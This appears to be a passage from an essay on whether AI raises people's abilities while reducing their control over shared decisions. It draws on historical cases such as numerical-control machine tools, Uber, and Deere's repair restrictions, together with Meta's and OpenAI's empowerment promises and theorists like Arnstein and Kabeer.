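Some organisations already use fewer people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. In the scientific papers, teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior members, while other teams had 2.89. Both examples fit the claim that human work becomes less attractive by comparison, though companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and AI projects may suit small teams.

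Institutions that need fewer people will not necessarily answer to them less. Workers' share of the US economy has stayed at around 60% for over a century, through many waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may replace people in nearly all mental work, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others. If workers' share fell substantially and governments then paid less attention to voters, that would be strong evidence for their view.

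Retired people are a partial counterexample. Governments need little work from them, but many democracies treat pensioners well because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state does need, and that nobody has yet seen a state that needs almost no one's work. The example still suggests that rights can protect people whose work the state no longer needs, at least for a while.

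*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a more specific route. Institutions bypass human deliberation because they see it as inefficient, and each time they do, fewer people remain who know how to question the software. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern falls too low to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if they have ways to contest decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts based on data, but the mechanism is plausible for a town like Ana's if its planners leave. Sahoo proposes reserving some important decisions for people, even if they are slower, because people lose the ability to deliberate when they don't practise.

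People can also lose control without first gaining any ability. The Australian government stopped assessors from changing people's level of home support because it wanted consistent decisions, not because applicants had started using AI.

### Agents that bargain for everyone

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier predicts nearly the opposite. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, people could settle conflicts over things like pollution by making deals. Finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them usually costs too much, so a government imposes a blunt rule instead. Krier thinks AI agents could remove most of that cost.

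For example, 10,000 residents who live near a factory rarely organise, because each has too little to gain from the effort. If each had an agent that knew their preferences, the agents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a price for accepting more pollution. Ana's agent could offer her upstairs neighbours money to let her run the ovens at four in the morning. For decisions about the character of a whole neighbourhood, Krier would give everyone an equal vote so that the rich couldn't outbid the rest.

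In the game, the 100 owners could use such agents to agree not to adopt, and each would end at 0 instead of −2. The deal wouldn't need to include everyone. If 61 owners agreed not to adopt and the other 39 adopted, the 61 would each end at −1.95, slightly better than −2. But the 39 outsiders would each end at 1.05, so every member would rather be outside the deal. A member who secretly broke it would gain 2.95.

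For this reason, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that bargaining fails even when it costs nothing. The firms can reach a deal but struggle to keep it, and they can't see how much their rivals have automated. Krier partly answers this, because he expects the state to enforce contracts and software to check compliance. If agents could verify who had adopted AI, each owner could put down a deposit of 3 and lose it for breaking the deal, which would be just enough to make cheating unprofitable.

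Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a tax equal to the cost that each adopter imposes on others. In the game this would be 4.95, enough to stop everyone from adopting. If each adoption cost the group only 2, the tax would be 1.98, and owners would still gain by adopting. The government would not have to decide in advance whether AI should spread, but it would have to measure the shared cost. It would also have to act in the owners' interests, and Krier acknowledges that nobody can force a government to keep its promises.

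Krier also wants agents to deliberate on people's behalf between elections, discussing policies with each other and looking for compromises. He cites research in which AI inferred general principles from a handful of a person's choices and used those principles to reconstruct the person's preferences. This suggests that an agent could represent Ana fairly well, but it doesn't show that the town's rules would then follow what its residents want. Even if they did, Ana would have effective freedom without making the decisions herself, and she might get no practice arguing with her neighbours.

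The evidence that AI raises collective control is still small in scale. AI agents have completed real trades between pairs of people, and an AI mediator has helped pairs of strangers reach better agreements. Reaching agreement among thousands of residents is much harder, especially when some would gain by misstating what they want. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has based a programme on the idea. The programme's thesis, by Obadia (2026), describes agents that could cheaply mobilise, negotiate and verify for people, but it is a research plan and presents no results.

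Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make bargaining easier but warn that the same ease can flood a market, as when employers receive too many applications to choose well. They suggest that websites may have to charge for each post to prevent this. Ana's bank could similarly charge a fee for every loan application and refund it if the application was serious. Businesses would send fewer applications, and the loan officers could go back to reading them all. The businesses wouldn't need to agree among themselves, but the bank would have to want its loan officers to do the reading again.

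## Earlier technologies that raised ability and reduced control

Ana's bank could rehire its loan officers, but it is not obliged to. Owners of earlier technologies had similar choices. Factory managers, ride-hailing companies and tractor makers all gave people tools that let them do more, but also took over decisions those people used to make.

### Machine tools and the machinist's judgment

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal into parts. Until the 1950s, a skilled machinist usually ran it by hand and decided how fast to cut, how deep and in what order. With *numerical control*, someone recorded those decisions beforehand as numbers on a punched tape, which the machine followed. Factories could then cut complicated aircraft parts that were very hard to make by hand, and produce them consistently. But whoever wrote the tape now made the decisions, and in large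 plants that was usually a programmer in an office.

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble argued that automation didn't have to work this way. His main evidence is a rival design that General Electric built in 1946 and 1947. The machine recorded a machinist's movements as he made the first part by hand, then repeated them. This "record-playback" system automated the work, but the instructions still came from the machinist.

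Numerical control prevailed anyway. According to *Social Choice in Machine Design*, lecture notes on an earlier essay by Noble, the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on it from 1949 to 1959, and the military spent $62 million on development alone. The early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. Their designers had assumed that programming would be trivial because they didn't realise how much machinists knew.

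Another rival, Specialmatic, let machinists set up the program at the machine. Rough Type's *The politics of programming* recounts that companies like General Electric and Westinghouse rushed to adopt MIT's system and never gave Specialmatic a chance. Noble argues that they did so because the military was paying, engineers admired the mathematics, and managers wanted to depend less on machinists. In the essay, Noble concludes that the design of machines reflects the ideology and power of the people who choose it, but that how the machines are used depends on struggles on the shop floor.

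Four British projects from the mid-1950s offer a rough comparison. All of them ended because the expected customers never appeared (Hamilton, 1997). This supports Noble's claim that ordinary demand can't explain the early American success, but it is much weaker evidence that managers wanted to take decisions away from machinists. The Air Force had another reason to prefer numerical control, because a recording can only repeat movements that a machinist can make.

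Noble's book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*. B. Kuttner, the president of a Michigan tool and die company, objected to Noble's account in an exchange of letters with the journalist James Fallows. Kuttner agreed that aerospace plants had separated programming from cutting, but said that such large bureaucracies had fewer than 10% of the installed machines. Most were in job shops, small firms that make parts to order, where he thought numerical control was the opposite of deskilling. Fallows admired Noble's history but doubted his suggestion that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers.

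Kuttner had a business interest in the technology, but his objection seems right, though incomplete. The same kind of machine could take decisions away from a machinist in an aircraft plant and give new ones to a machinist in a job shop. If so, machinists lost control because of how employers divided the work, and the machine only made that division possible.

Even in the large plants, machinists kept some influence. Tapes contained mistakes, and a machinist had to slow the cutter or stop it before it ruined an expensive part. Noble found that operators at an arms factory in Kongsberg, Norway, edited the programs themselves, with the support of a strong union. Later machines had their own computers, which made editing at the machine much easier. Machinists could therefore regain some of their decisions without giving up the precision.

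### Drivers and sellers who work through a platform

Ride-hailing apps let people with cars find passengers without knowing a dispatcher or waiting at a taxi rank. Online marketplaces similarly help shops find customers. Independent sellers account for about 60% of sales in Amazon's store, and many of them could not have reached so many customers on their own.

In return, the platform makes many of the decisions that a self-employed person would normally make. The UK Supreme Court examined this in 2021, when it ruled that a group of Uber drivers were workers with rights such as the minimum wage. Drivers chose when to work, but Uber set the fares and contract terms, penalised drivers who turned down too many trips, and restricted their contact with passengers. The court noted that drivers could earn more only by working longer hours.

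Fares have since become harder for drivers to understand. Uber used to pay British drivers a fare based on time and distance, less a fixed commission. In 2023 it introduced a system that sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford studied the change in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), using records of about 1.5 million trips that 258 drivers had obtained from the company. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. After inflation, most of the drivers earned less per hour than before the change. The drivers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical. No individual driver could have discovered the pattern from her own payslips.

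The reasons for removal from a platform can be just as hard to understand. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's removal of several drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no evidence that this review was much more than symbolic and ordered the company to explain the decisions.

A marketplace can also affect sellers' prices without setting them. In a 2023 lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states alleged that Amazon pushed sellers far down its search results if they offered lower prices on other websites. Amazon denies breaking the law. If the allegation is true, a seller can still charge less elsewhere, but she would lose many of the customers she joined Amazon to reach. Ana would face the same choice if the delivery app penalized her for selling bread at a lower price on her own website.

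A driver can use two apps, and a seller can list the same kettle in two stores. This gives them some protection, but they can't move their ratings or regular customers from one to the other. A second app also helps a driver very little if it sets fares the same way.

Drivers and sellers have recovered some control through law. An EU regulation that took effect in 2020 required marketplaces to disclose the main factors behind their rankings, and usually to give sellers 30 days' notice and reasons before closing their accounts. A later directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or remove a worker, and EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. In the United States, Massachusetts voters in 2024 and California's legislature in 2025 gave ride-hailing drivers a way to bargain collectively. The EU rules mostly let people understand and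 contest a platform's decisions, while collective bargaining goes further because it could give drivers a say in fares.

### Tractors that farmers own but can't fully repair

A modern combine harvester can steer itself by satellite and adjust its settings as the crop changes, so one person can harvest a very large area. But a fault in one of its many small computers can stop the whole machine. A farmer who has always repaired her own equipment may find the faulty part, replace it, and still be unable to start the engine.

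Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors, controlled the software needed for many of these repairs. According to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* (2026), a law firm's summary of the dispute, the FTC and several states alleged in early 2025 that only Deere's program Service ADVISOR could do every electronic repair, and that only authorised dealers could get the full version. They said farmers and independent mechanics could get a weaker version that couldn't reprogram the onboard computers or search Deere's database of known problems. Their lawsuit cited internal documents in which Deere treated its repair restrictions as a way to sell more parts.

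Deere replied that it couldn't have a monopoly on repairs, because its dealers did them. Judge Iain Johnston rejected this argument in June 2025, reasoning that Deere could exclude competitors by deciding who got the software, even if it never repaired a tractor itself. He also thought that farmers who knew about the restrictions when they bought a machine might not realize how much the restrictions would matter over its lifetime. His ruling only allowed the case to continue, and Deere later settled without admitting wrongdoing.

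The repair restrictions matter most at planting and harvest, when every farm in the area needs its machines at once. Welch (2026), testifying in Rhode Island for the campaign group PIRG, said that farmers could wait weeks for a technician. PIRG estimates that downtime costs the state's farmers $1.4 million a year. Some of that downtime would happen even without the restrictions, so the restrictions themselves probably cost farmers less.

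Some farmers hacked their own tractors, while others pressed for agreements and laws. In 2023, farm organisations signed agreements with four large manufacturers, which promised to provide tools and manuals. Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026) notes that the organisations promised in return not to support laws that went further. They thereby gave up some of their political influence, but had little or no means of enforcing the manufacturers' promises. The tools were often unavailable, too expensive or worse than what dealers had, according to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*.

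Colorado passed the first repair law for farm equipment the same year. Bedayn (2023), in *Colorado becomes 1st state to pass 'right to repair' for farmers*, reports that it requires manufacturers to provide the necessary manuals, tools, parts and software. But Foley & Lardner (2023) point out that it exempts manufacturers with a nationwide agreement that gives farmers the same access.

Other states have been slow to follow. By July 2026, 13 states had some kind of repair law, but Faegre Drinker list only Colorado's as covering farm equipment, and several of the others exclude it. Congress had passed no general repair law. Iowa Public Radio's *‘Right to repair’ farm equipment bill passes Iowa House* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the state's lower house approved a farm equipment repair bill that would also make farmers the owners of the data their machines collect. Iowa was still not among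 the 13 states in July.

Deere made some concessions during the FTC's lawsuit, including a new repair tool that cost $195 per tractor. AgWeb's *Right To Repair Granted* describes the tool as an apparent response to the case. A year later, about a thousand people a day were using it, according to a *Wired* article quoted in Tsai's *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026). That is a small number, but judging the tool by how many people use it would be Morriss's exercise fallacy, since a farmer who never opens the program may still get a better price from a dealer who knows she could use it.

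### What the Deere settlements give back

The FTC and five states settled with Deere on 8 July 2026. According to the FTC, the settlement requires Deere for ten years to give farmers and independent mechanics the same repair capabilities as its dealers. Farmers and mechanics will be able to clear fault codes, make a tractor accept a new electronic part, and restart a machine that has shut down because of its emissions controls. When Deere makes a new tool available to more than half of its US dealers, it has to offer the tool to everyone else. Dealers may not retaliate against farmers who do their own repairs. The order becomes binding once a judge signs it.

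Farmers had also brought a class action, which Deere agreed to settle in April 2026 for $99 million and a similar ten-year promise of repair tools. The money goes to people who paid dealers for certain repairs between January 2018 and May 2026. According to a court document described by Tsai, the settlement recovers 26% to 53% of what farmers were overcharged, compared with a typical 5% to 15% in such cases.

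The settlement would give each farmer a small sum. 404 Media estimates about $395 each, if $79 million remains after legal fees and more than 200,000 farmers share it. Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026), a guide from a group critical of the deal, lists maximum deductions of $45 million for lawyers and $6 million for expenses. This would leave $48 million, or at most $240 each, before administrative costs. Farmers who file claims may get more than these averages, because those who don't file get nothing. But anyone who stays in the class gives up the right to sue Deere over the same matters, even if they don't file a claim.

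Farmers also depend on repair records to get their share of the settlement. Jared Wilson, a farmer in Missouri, examined records from his own farm and 12 others and alleged that repairs were missing, duplicated or assigned to people who had already sold the machine. Wilson asked the court to suspend the settlement deadlines for at least 90 days (Martin, 2026, *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines*), but the judge refused (Neeley, 2026, *Judge Denies Farm Challenge to $99M John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*). Farmers had until 31 December to file claims.

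The FTC's settlement is much better for farmers, since it has stronger enforcement and leaves them free to sue. 404 Media adds that it ties "fair and reasonable" prices for repair tools more closely to what dealers pay. Farmers get back the power to repair their machines, but they still depend on the manufacturer to do it. The owner of a 1970s tractor could repair it with hand tools, while the owner of a new one will need software from Deere, on terms that regulators supervise.

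### Washing machines and the housewife's week

Household appliances also disappointed many of their users, but for a different reason. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked why American housewives still worked such long hours after getting washing machines, vacuum cleaners and modern stoves. Time-use studies showed that full-time housewives did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

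Cowan found that household machines had changed both the amount of work and who did it. A washing machine made each load much easier, but families began to expect clean clothes more often. Servants and commercial laundries became less common, so housewives took on work that households had once paid others to do. Some inventions mainly relieved other members of the family. Stoves that didn't burn wood, for example, spared husbands and sons from chopping it, but housewives still had to cook.

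These women had more power-to, because one person could keep a family cleaner and better fed than before. Cowan argued that they didn't get the free time they had expected from the machines. But the manufacturer of a washing machine couldn't tell its owner when to use it, or raise the price of each wash after she had bought it, so for the most part housewives lost an expected gain rather than control. However, if every family on the street sends its children out in clean shirts, a mother who doesn't may face disapproval, and she can't lower the standard by herself, although the decision about her children's shirts is still hers.

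Time spent on housework did eventually fall. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that American women aged 18 to 64 did about six hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and by 2005 about 12 hours less than in 1965. Her figures show an earlier decline than those for full-time housewives, partly because they include employed women, whose numbers grew over the century. Appliances may have helped women take paid jobs, and having a job gave many women a reason to do less at home. The extra ability may therefore have mainly helped women who had another good use for their time.

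Ana could lose her free month in a similar way. If landlords and tax officials come to expect longer and better documents because everyone can produce them, she could end up spending the month on paperwork again. This loss would be separate from the loss of her vote on the planning panel.

### Fishermen with phones

Mobile phones gave some people more ability and more control at once. *The Digital Provide* (2007), by the economist Robert Jensen, studies fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala, where phone coverage spread along the coast between 1997 and 2001. Before coverage arrived, fishermen brought their catch to a nearby beach market without knowing whether any buyers were left. On some days they had to throw fish away while buyers a few miles along the coast had none.

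A fisherman with a phone could call several markets from his boat and land his catch where the price was highest. The fishermen stopped wasting fish, their profits rose by about 8% on average, and consumers paid about 4% less. Phone coverage reached different parts of the coast at different times, so Jensen could compare places with and without it, which makes it fairly likely that phones caused the change.

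Phones gave the fishermen more control by letting them turn down a buyer who offered too little. The phone company neither set the price of fish nor decided which buyer a fisherman could call. A fisherman who had borrowed from a dealer and promised him the catch would have benefited much less from a phone, because he could sell to only one buyer.

### When more ability comes with less control

The clearest difference between these cases seems to be whether a company or employer kept a say in the activity after people began using the technology.

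| Technology | Who kept a say | What people could see | How they could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools in large plants | The employer | The program's effects, but not always the reasons for it | By changing jobs |
| Ride-hailing apps and marketplaces | The platform | Little about pay, rankings or removal | By giving up ratings and customers |
| Farm machinery | The manufacturer | Repair limits, but not their full cost | By replacing a very expensive machine |
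| Household appliances | Nobody outside the home | How the machine worked | By using it less |
| Fishermen's phones | Nobody, over sales of fish | Prices in several markets | By calling another buyer |

A single supplier makes the loss worse, as with Deere's repair software, but people can lose control without one. Machinists could choose among many employers, but this didn't help them much if the large plants all divided the work the same way. Hidden rules mainly make a loss harder to notice and contest. A driver who can see how Uber calculates her pay still can't change it. How hard it is to leave matters more, because people who can leave easily can avoid a bad rule even if they don't fully understand it. Emerson's theory of dependence would predict this.

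In these cases, organising did more to help people regain control than to keep them from losing it. American machinists had strong unions but still lost the power to make decisions in the large plants, while housewives and fishermen kept theirs without a union. The Norwegian operators, the ride-hailing drivers and the farmers all regained some control by acting together. But the farm organisations' 2023 agreements are a reminder that an organised group can also settle for too little. Five cases with known outcomes can't establish a general rule, but they give reasons to consider these conditions when judging a new technology.

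By that standard, Ana's AI assistant is more like the tractor than the washing machine, because the AI provider keeps some control over it as long as she uses it. An open-weight model on her own laptop would be closer to the washing machine. Neither comparison fits the software that writes the planning rules, because Ana doesn't use it.

Unlike most of the earlier machines, that software also makes the decision itself. The tape in a machine tool carried out a programmer's decisions, and the lock on a tractor enforced a policy that someone at Deere had chosen. Platforms fall in between, because software calculates each driver's pay but managers choose its goals. In Ana's town, perhaps nobody chose the planning rules.

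This makes the remedy for tractors less useful. Farmers wanted to do a task, so a court could help them by making Deere share its tools. If a court gave Ana a copy of the planning software, she could predict the next rule and perhaps find mistakes in it, but she still wouldn't have a vote. She would get that back only if the council changed who decides.

People in the earlier cases also had influence because the technology still depended on them. Machinists could correct a bad tape or let it ruin the part, and Uber couldn't carry passengers without drivers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this influence. Self-driving taxis already do, because drivers can't bargain over fares when the cars run without them.

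However, AI could make some of the older losses easier to reverse. Researchers needed the cooperation of 258 drivers to work out how Uber's share of the fare had changed. A drivers' association with a good AI assistant could probably repeat that analysis every month, and a farmer could ask one to interpret a fault code during harvest. But the association would still need the company's records, and the farmer would still need permission to clear the code.

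## What companies and political theorists mean by empowerment

A farmer can use an AI assistant to find out what a fault code on her tractor means, but the manufacturer decides whether she may clear it. When AI companies promise to empower people, they mostly mean help like the assistant's. Many political theorists use the word only for a change in who decides, such as the farmer gaining the right to clear the code herself.

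### What Meta and OpenAI promise

In July 2025, Zuckerberg set out Meta's aims in a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He expanded on them in the August 2026 essay for Meta in which he imagined a superintelligent lawyer for everyone. OpenAI has made similar promises. Its chief executive, Altman (2026), lists "democratization" and "empowerment" separately in *Our principles*. Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) in *Built for broad benefit*.

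| Statement | What people will be able to do | What say they will have in shared decisions | How they will get that say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, July 2025 | Achieve their goals, create things, be better friends | "greater agency to improve the world" | No mechanism |
| Meta, August 2026 | Learn any subject, start businesses, invent things | "a greater role in shaping the world than today" | Wide access, competition between agents, a board that approves safety criteria |
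| Altman, April 2026 | Achieve their goals, learn more, pursue their dreams | Key decisions about AI "made via democratic processes" | No mechanism |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Use a personal AGI however they choose | A collective decision about the path of AI | An international organisation that could slow development |

Nearly every concrete promise in Meta's 2025 letter concerns a person's own life. Zuckerberg also says people will "improve the world", but not whether they will do so by making decisions together or by pursuing their own projects. He adds that Meta will have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", so Meta would keep that decision.

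In the longer essay, Zuckerberg lists six things that everyone will have. Five are tools, knowledge or scientific benefits, and the sixth is free or affordable access to them. The nearest thing to a joint decision is the auction for extra computing power, which he says will direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". But an auction gives capacity to the side that bids the most money, however many people are on each side. Suppose Ana and 99 other residents would each pay $20 for the computing they need to challenge a new planning rule, and a property developer would pay $3,000 for the same capacity. The residents' bids come to $2,000, so the developer gets it.

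Zuckerberg also gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to check each release against them. This limit on his own power has some value. But the people who use Meta's models don't choose the directors, and Zuckerberg calls Meta a founder-controlled company. The directors' new power also applies only to safety, not to prices or the use of customers' data.

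Altman distinguishes more clearly than Zuckerberg between having access to AI and having a say in decisions about it. He writes that "in addition to giving everyone access to AI", society needs democratic decisions about it. However, he says only that these decisions should be "not just made by AI labs", without specifying how much say the labs would keep or describing a vote or a body that would make the decisions. Under "empowerment", he promises users as much autonomy as OpenAI "reasonably can" allow. He can also imagine periods when the company would trade some of users' empowerment for more resilience to AI's risks. OpenAI would decide on the trade and tell people about it.

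OpenAI's policy agenda (2026) is more specific. It supports laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers report on catastrophic risks and safety incidents. It also wants Congress to require a federal centre to test the most capable models, and would then like federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Laws like these are a way for the public to control AI companies, because voters elect the legislators. But laws about catastrophes wouldn't give Ana any say over the price of her assistant or whether her town may replace a panel with software.

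### Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power

Zuckerberg could reply that people don't need a vote on everything if they have enough power of their own. He argues that because people want incompatible things, no single AI system could serve all their values, so whoever controlled it would have to favour some people over others, even with the best intentions. He thinks it is safer for many people to have capable agents and use them to check companies, governments and one another.

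For this to work, people would only have to make institutions worse off for ignoring them, even if the institutions remained stronger. Ana's bank, for example, could lower the credit limits of 2,000 businesses overnight, and at present none of them would know about the others. If each had a good agent, the agents could compare the new limits within an hour, work out which rule the bank seems to be following, and ask other lenders for offers. The bank would still set the limits, but it would have to expect a reaction. Ana might gain more from this than from voting every few years.

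Zuckerberg wants several leading laboratories whose models have different values, and he supports open models that people can run themselves, so people wouldn't have to rely on Meta alone. He also has a point that a laboratory would concentrate power more by keeping its best models to itself than by selling them.

Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, points out that many of his policy requests would help Meta. For example, he wants to protect training one model on another's answers, which would let Meta learn from its rivals' work. That is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

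### Having access without having control

The agents could check Ana's bank only as long as their providers let them. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that a person with a free agent still depends on the company that controls the model, the computers, the policies and the updates. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, adds that Meta is one of five companies that own two thirds of the world's computing power. So power might spread among the people who use AI while staying concentrated in the companies that supply it.

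For example, Zuckerberg promises a privacy mode in which even Meta can't see what people tell their agents. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that when he made this promise, Meta's policies allowed it to train its systems on nearly every interaction with its existing assistant, although it had recently added an incognito mode. Meta can improve those terms, but its users can't.

In the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not (yet) for everyone*, Brendan Luyt, who teaches information studies in Singapore, recalls that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries on the grounds that everyone deserved useful tools and information. Luyt thinks the main beneficiary was Facebook, which expanded into new markets. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote Matt Lane of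 the campaign group Fight for the Future, who agrees with Zuckerberg that open models matter. But Lane says that if everyone used models designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the models were open.

Zuckerberg accepts that an AI system able to improve itself might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same power supply, and so become stronger than everyone else combined. To prevent this, he proposes that companies devote most of their computing to people's own goals. Suppose they devote 90% to people and 10% to the self-improving system, which gets 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing. The system then has 10 × 100 = 1,000 units of intelligence and people have 90, so the system has 92% of the total. For people to keep even half, the system could have no more than about 1% of the computing.

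The companies could prevent this by passing every improvement on to people's agents. People would then keep their 90%, but the balance of power would depend on the goodwill of a few companies, which is what Zuckerberg wanted to avoid.

### A word from political movements

Political activists used "empowerment" long before AI companies did. *Beyond the prepositions* (Gaventa, 2020) recounts that in the United States of the 1960s, it meant oppressed people gaining power and overcoming domination. Feminists working in international development later used it in much the same way. One of them, Srilatha Batliwala, complained in 2007 that development agencies had come to use the word for individual fulfilment, with little attention to why people were powerless. Other critics call this usage "empowerment lite".

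Batliwala's complaint fits Meta's letter quite well, since an AI that helps someone become a better friend offers individual fulfilment. It fits OpenAI less well, because Altman keeps the political part under another heading. The complaint may also ask too much of a company, since the maker of a washing machine can sell a useful product without giving housewives more political power. But Zuckerberg claims that his product will give everyone a greater role in shaping the world, so it is fair to ask how.

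Jo Rowlands, who studied women's groups in Honduras, helped to popularise a division of power into four forms: "power over", "power to", "power with" and "power within". "Power with" comes from acting together. *Power through* (Galiè and Farnworth, 2019) describes "power within" as the self-confidence to act. Ana's assistant has increased her "power to", and perhaps also her "power within" if she now understands her lease well enough to argue with her landlord. It hasn't increased her "power with", because it hasn't given her anyone to act with.

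Gaventa argues that people who lack "power within" and "power with" are unlikely to have much success in challenging those who have power over them. In Zuckerberg's essay, people mainly compete with and check each other. He says very little about how they might organise, although ride-hailing drivers and farmers regained some control by organising.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, wanted to distinguish real influence from the appearance of it. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens have to determine the result. The examples in the last column apply her ladder to Ana's town and to AI companies.

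| Rung | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens have full managerial power | A town's residents own and run their own model |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the seats | Residents have a majority on the body that sets planning rules |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens negotiate with officials | The council and residents have to agree on each rule |
| 5. Placation | Citizens advise, but officials decide | One resident joins a board that can outvote her |
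| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions | A chatbot's users rate its answers |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell citizens what will happen | OpenAI explains a change in its principles |
| 2. Therapy | Officials try to "cure" citizens instead of the problem | The council answers complaints with a course on trusting AI |
| 1. Manipulation | Citizens lend their names to a plan | A residents' committee exists only to promote the software |

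Arnstein calls rungs 3 to 5 tokenism when officials offer nothing more. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials gathered 300 residents to discuss a plan the residents had not helped write. An official called the meeting "participation in planning" and asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

Giving everyone an AI agent doesn't correspond to any rung of Arnstein's ladder, because it doesn't settle who determines the result. It could still help people already on the ladder. Arnstein thought that citizens on advisory boards did better if they had good technical advice and an organised community behind them. She describes residents who signed up to support a new neighbourhood centre without an adviser to explain the legal fine print, and later found that the centre only referred people to the same old agencies. An AI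 assistant could probably have explained the fine print, but the residents would still have needed a way to reject the plan.

Higher rungs aren't always better for the people on them. In Providence, Rhode Island, almost all the elected residents at one planning meeting were attending three to five meetings a week. Ana would like a say in the planning rules, but baking takes up her time and she may not want to help run an AI company. Arnstein also warned that there might be 150 rungs in real life, and that citizens differ in what they want, as do officials.

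### Ana's gains in Kabeer's terms

The economist Naila Kabeer's definition of empowerment can be used to assess what Ana has gained as well as what she has lost. *Resources, Agency, Achievements* (Kabeer, 1999) defines women's empowerment as a process in which people who have been denied the ability to make strategic life choices acquire it. Strategic choices are those that shape many others, such as where to live or whether to marry. By this definition, a faster way to write memos doesn't empower an executive who has always had plenty of choices, though he may be powerful.

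Kabeer (2005), in *Gender equality and women's empowerment*, divides empowerment into resources (the means of acting), agency (making choices and carrying them out) and achievements (the results). She uses "power to" for people's ability to make and act on their own life choices, even when others oppose them. This is narrower than "power to" in the sense of an ability to bring about any outcome, such as finishing the accounts.

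Ana's assistant is a new resource, but Kabeer also asks on what terms people get their resources. A woman who has money only as a dependent in her family may have few real choices about how to live. As a customer, Ana is in a better position, though the provider can change the terms. She has also lost a resource, her seat on the panel, through which she could influence the rules.

Kabeer distinguishes *effective* agency, which is carrying out a given role better, from *transformative* agency, which is challenging the limits of that role. In India, fewer children died as more women learned to read, which she interprets as mothers carrying out their role better. The gap between girls' and boys' death rates also narrowed, and she considers this transformative because the women were acting against the belief that daughters were worth less than sons. Ana's afternoon of paperwork is effective agency.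 If she used her free time to organise other shopkeepers and get the panel back, that would be transformative.

Ana's achievements are the finished accounts and the free month. To judge whether they show empowerment, Kabeer would want to know why Ana began using AI. Kabeer regards a paid job as better evidence of empowerment if a woman takes it to gain independence than if she takes it because she has no other way to survive. Similarly, if Ana adopted the assistant only because every other bakery had one, her free month is weaker evidence.

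By Kabeer's standard, Ana has become more effective but probably not more empowered. That would change if the free month let her make a strategic choice she couldn't make before, such as opening the second shop. The standard may be too demanding for everyday use, since a month of free time is valuable even if it changes nothing else. Kabeer can accept that the time is valuable. In a talk that BroadAgenda reported, she called gains in welfare and living standards good things that don't necessarily challenge power.

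Her work also suggests that counting the decisions people take part in would measure empowerment better than counting the tasks they complete with AI. She cites a study in rural Bangladesh in which women without education took part in 1.1 decisions on average, compared with 2.3 for women with secondary education. An AI company could ask its customers how many of the decisions that affect them they take part in, and ask again a year later, when Ana would have reported fewer.

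### Whether people notice what they have lost

A survey like that would work only if people could judge their own position. Kabeer points out that alternatives must be visible as well as real before people can choose them. A baker who moves to Ana's town next year may never learn that residents once voted on planning rules, so she won't feel the lack of a vote.

People can misjudge even a simple gain such as speed. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed it had cut it by about 20%.

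METR did not find that slowdown again when it repeated the experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the 2025 trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were 4% faster, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks where it would help most. The 2025 trial remains good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool is helping them, at least while the tool is new to them.

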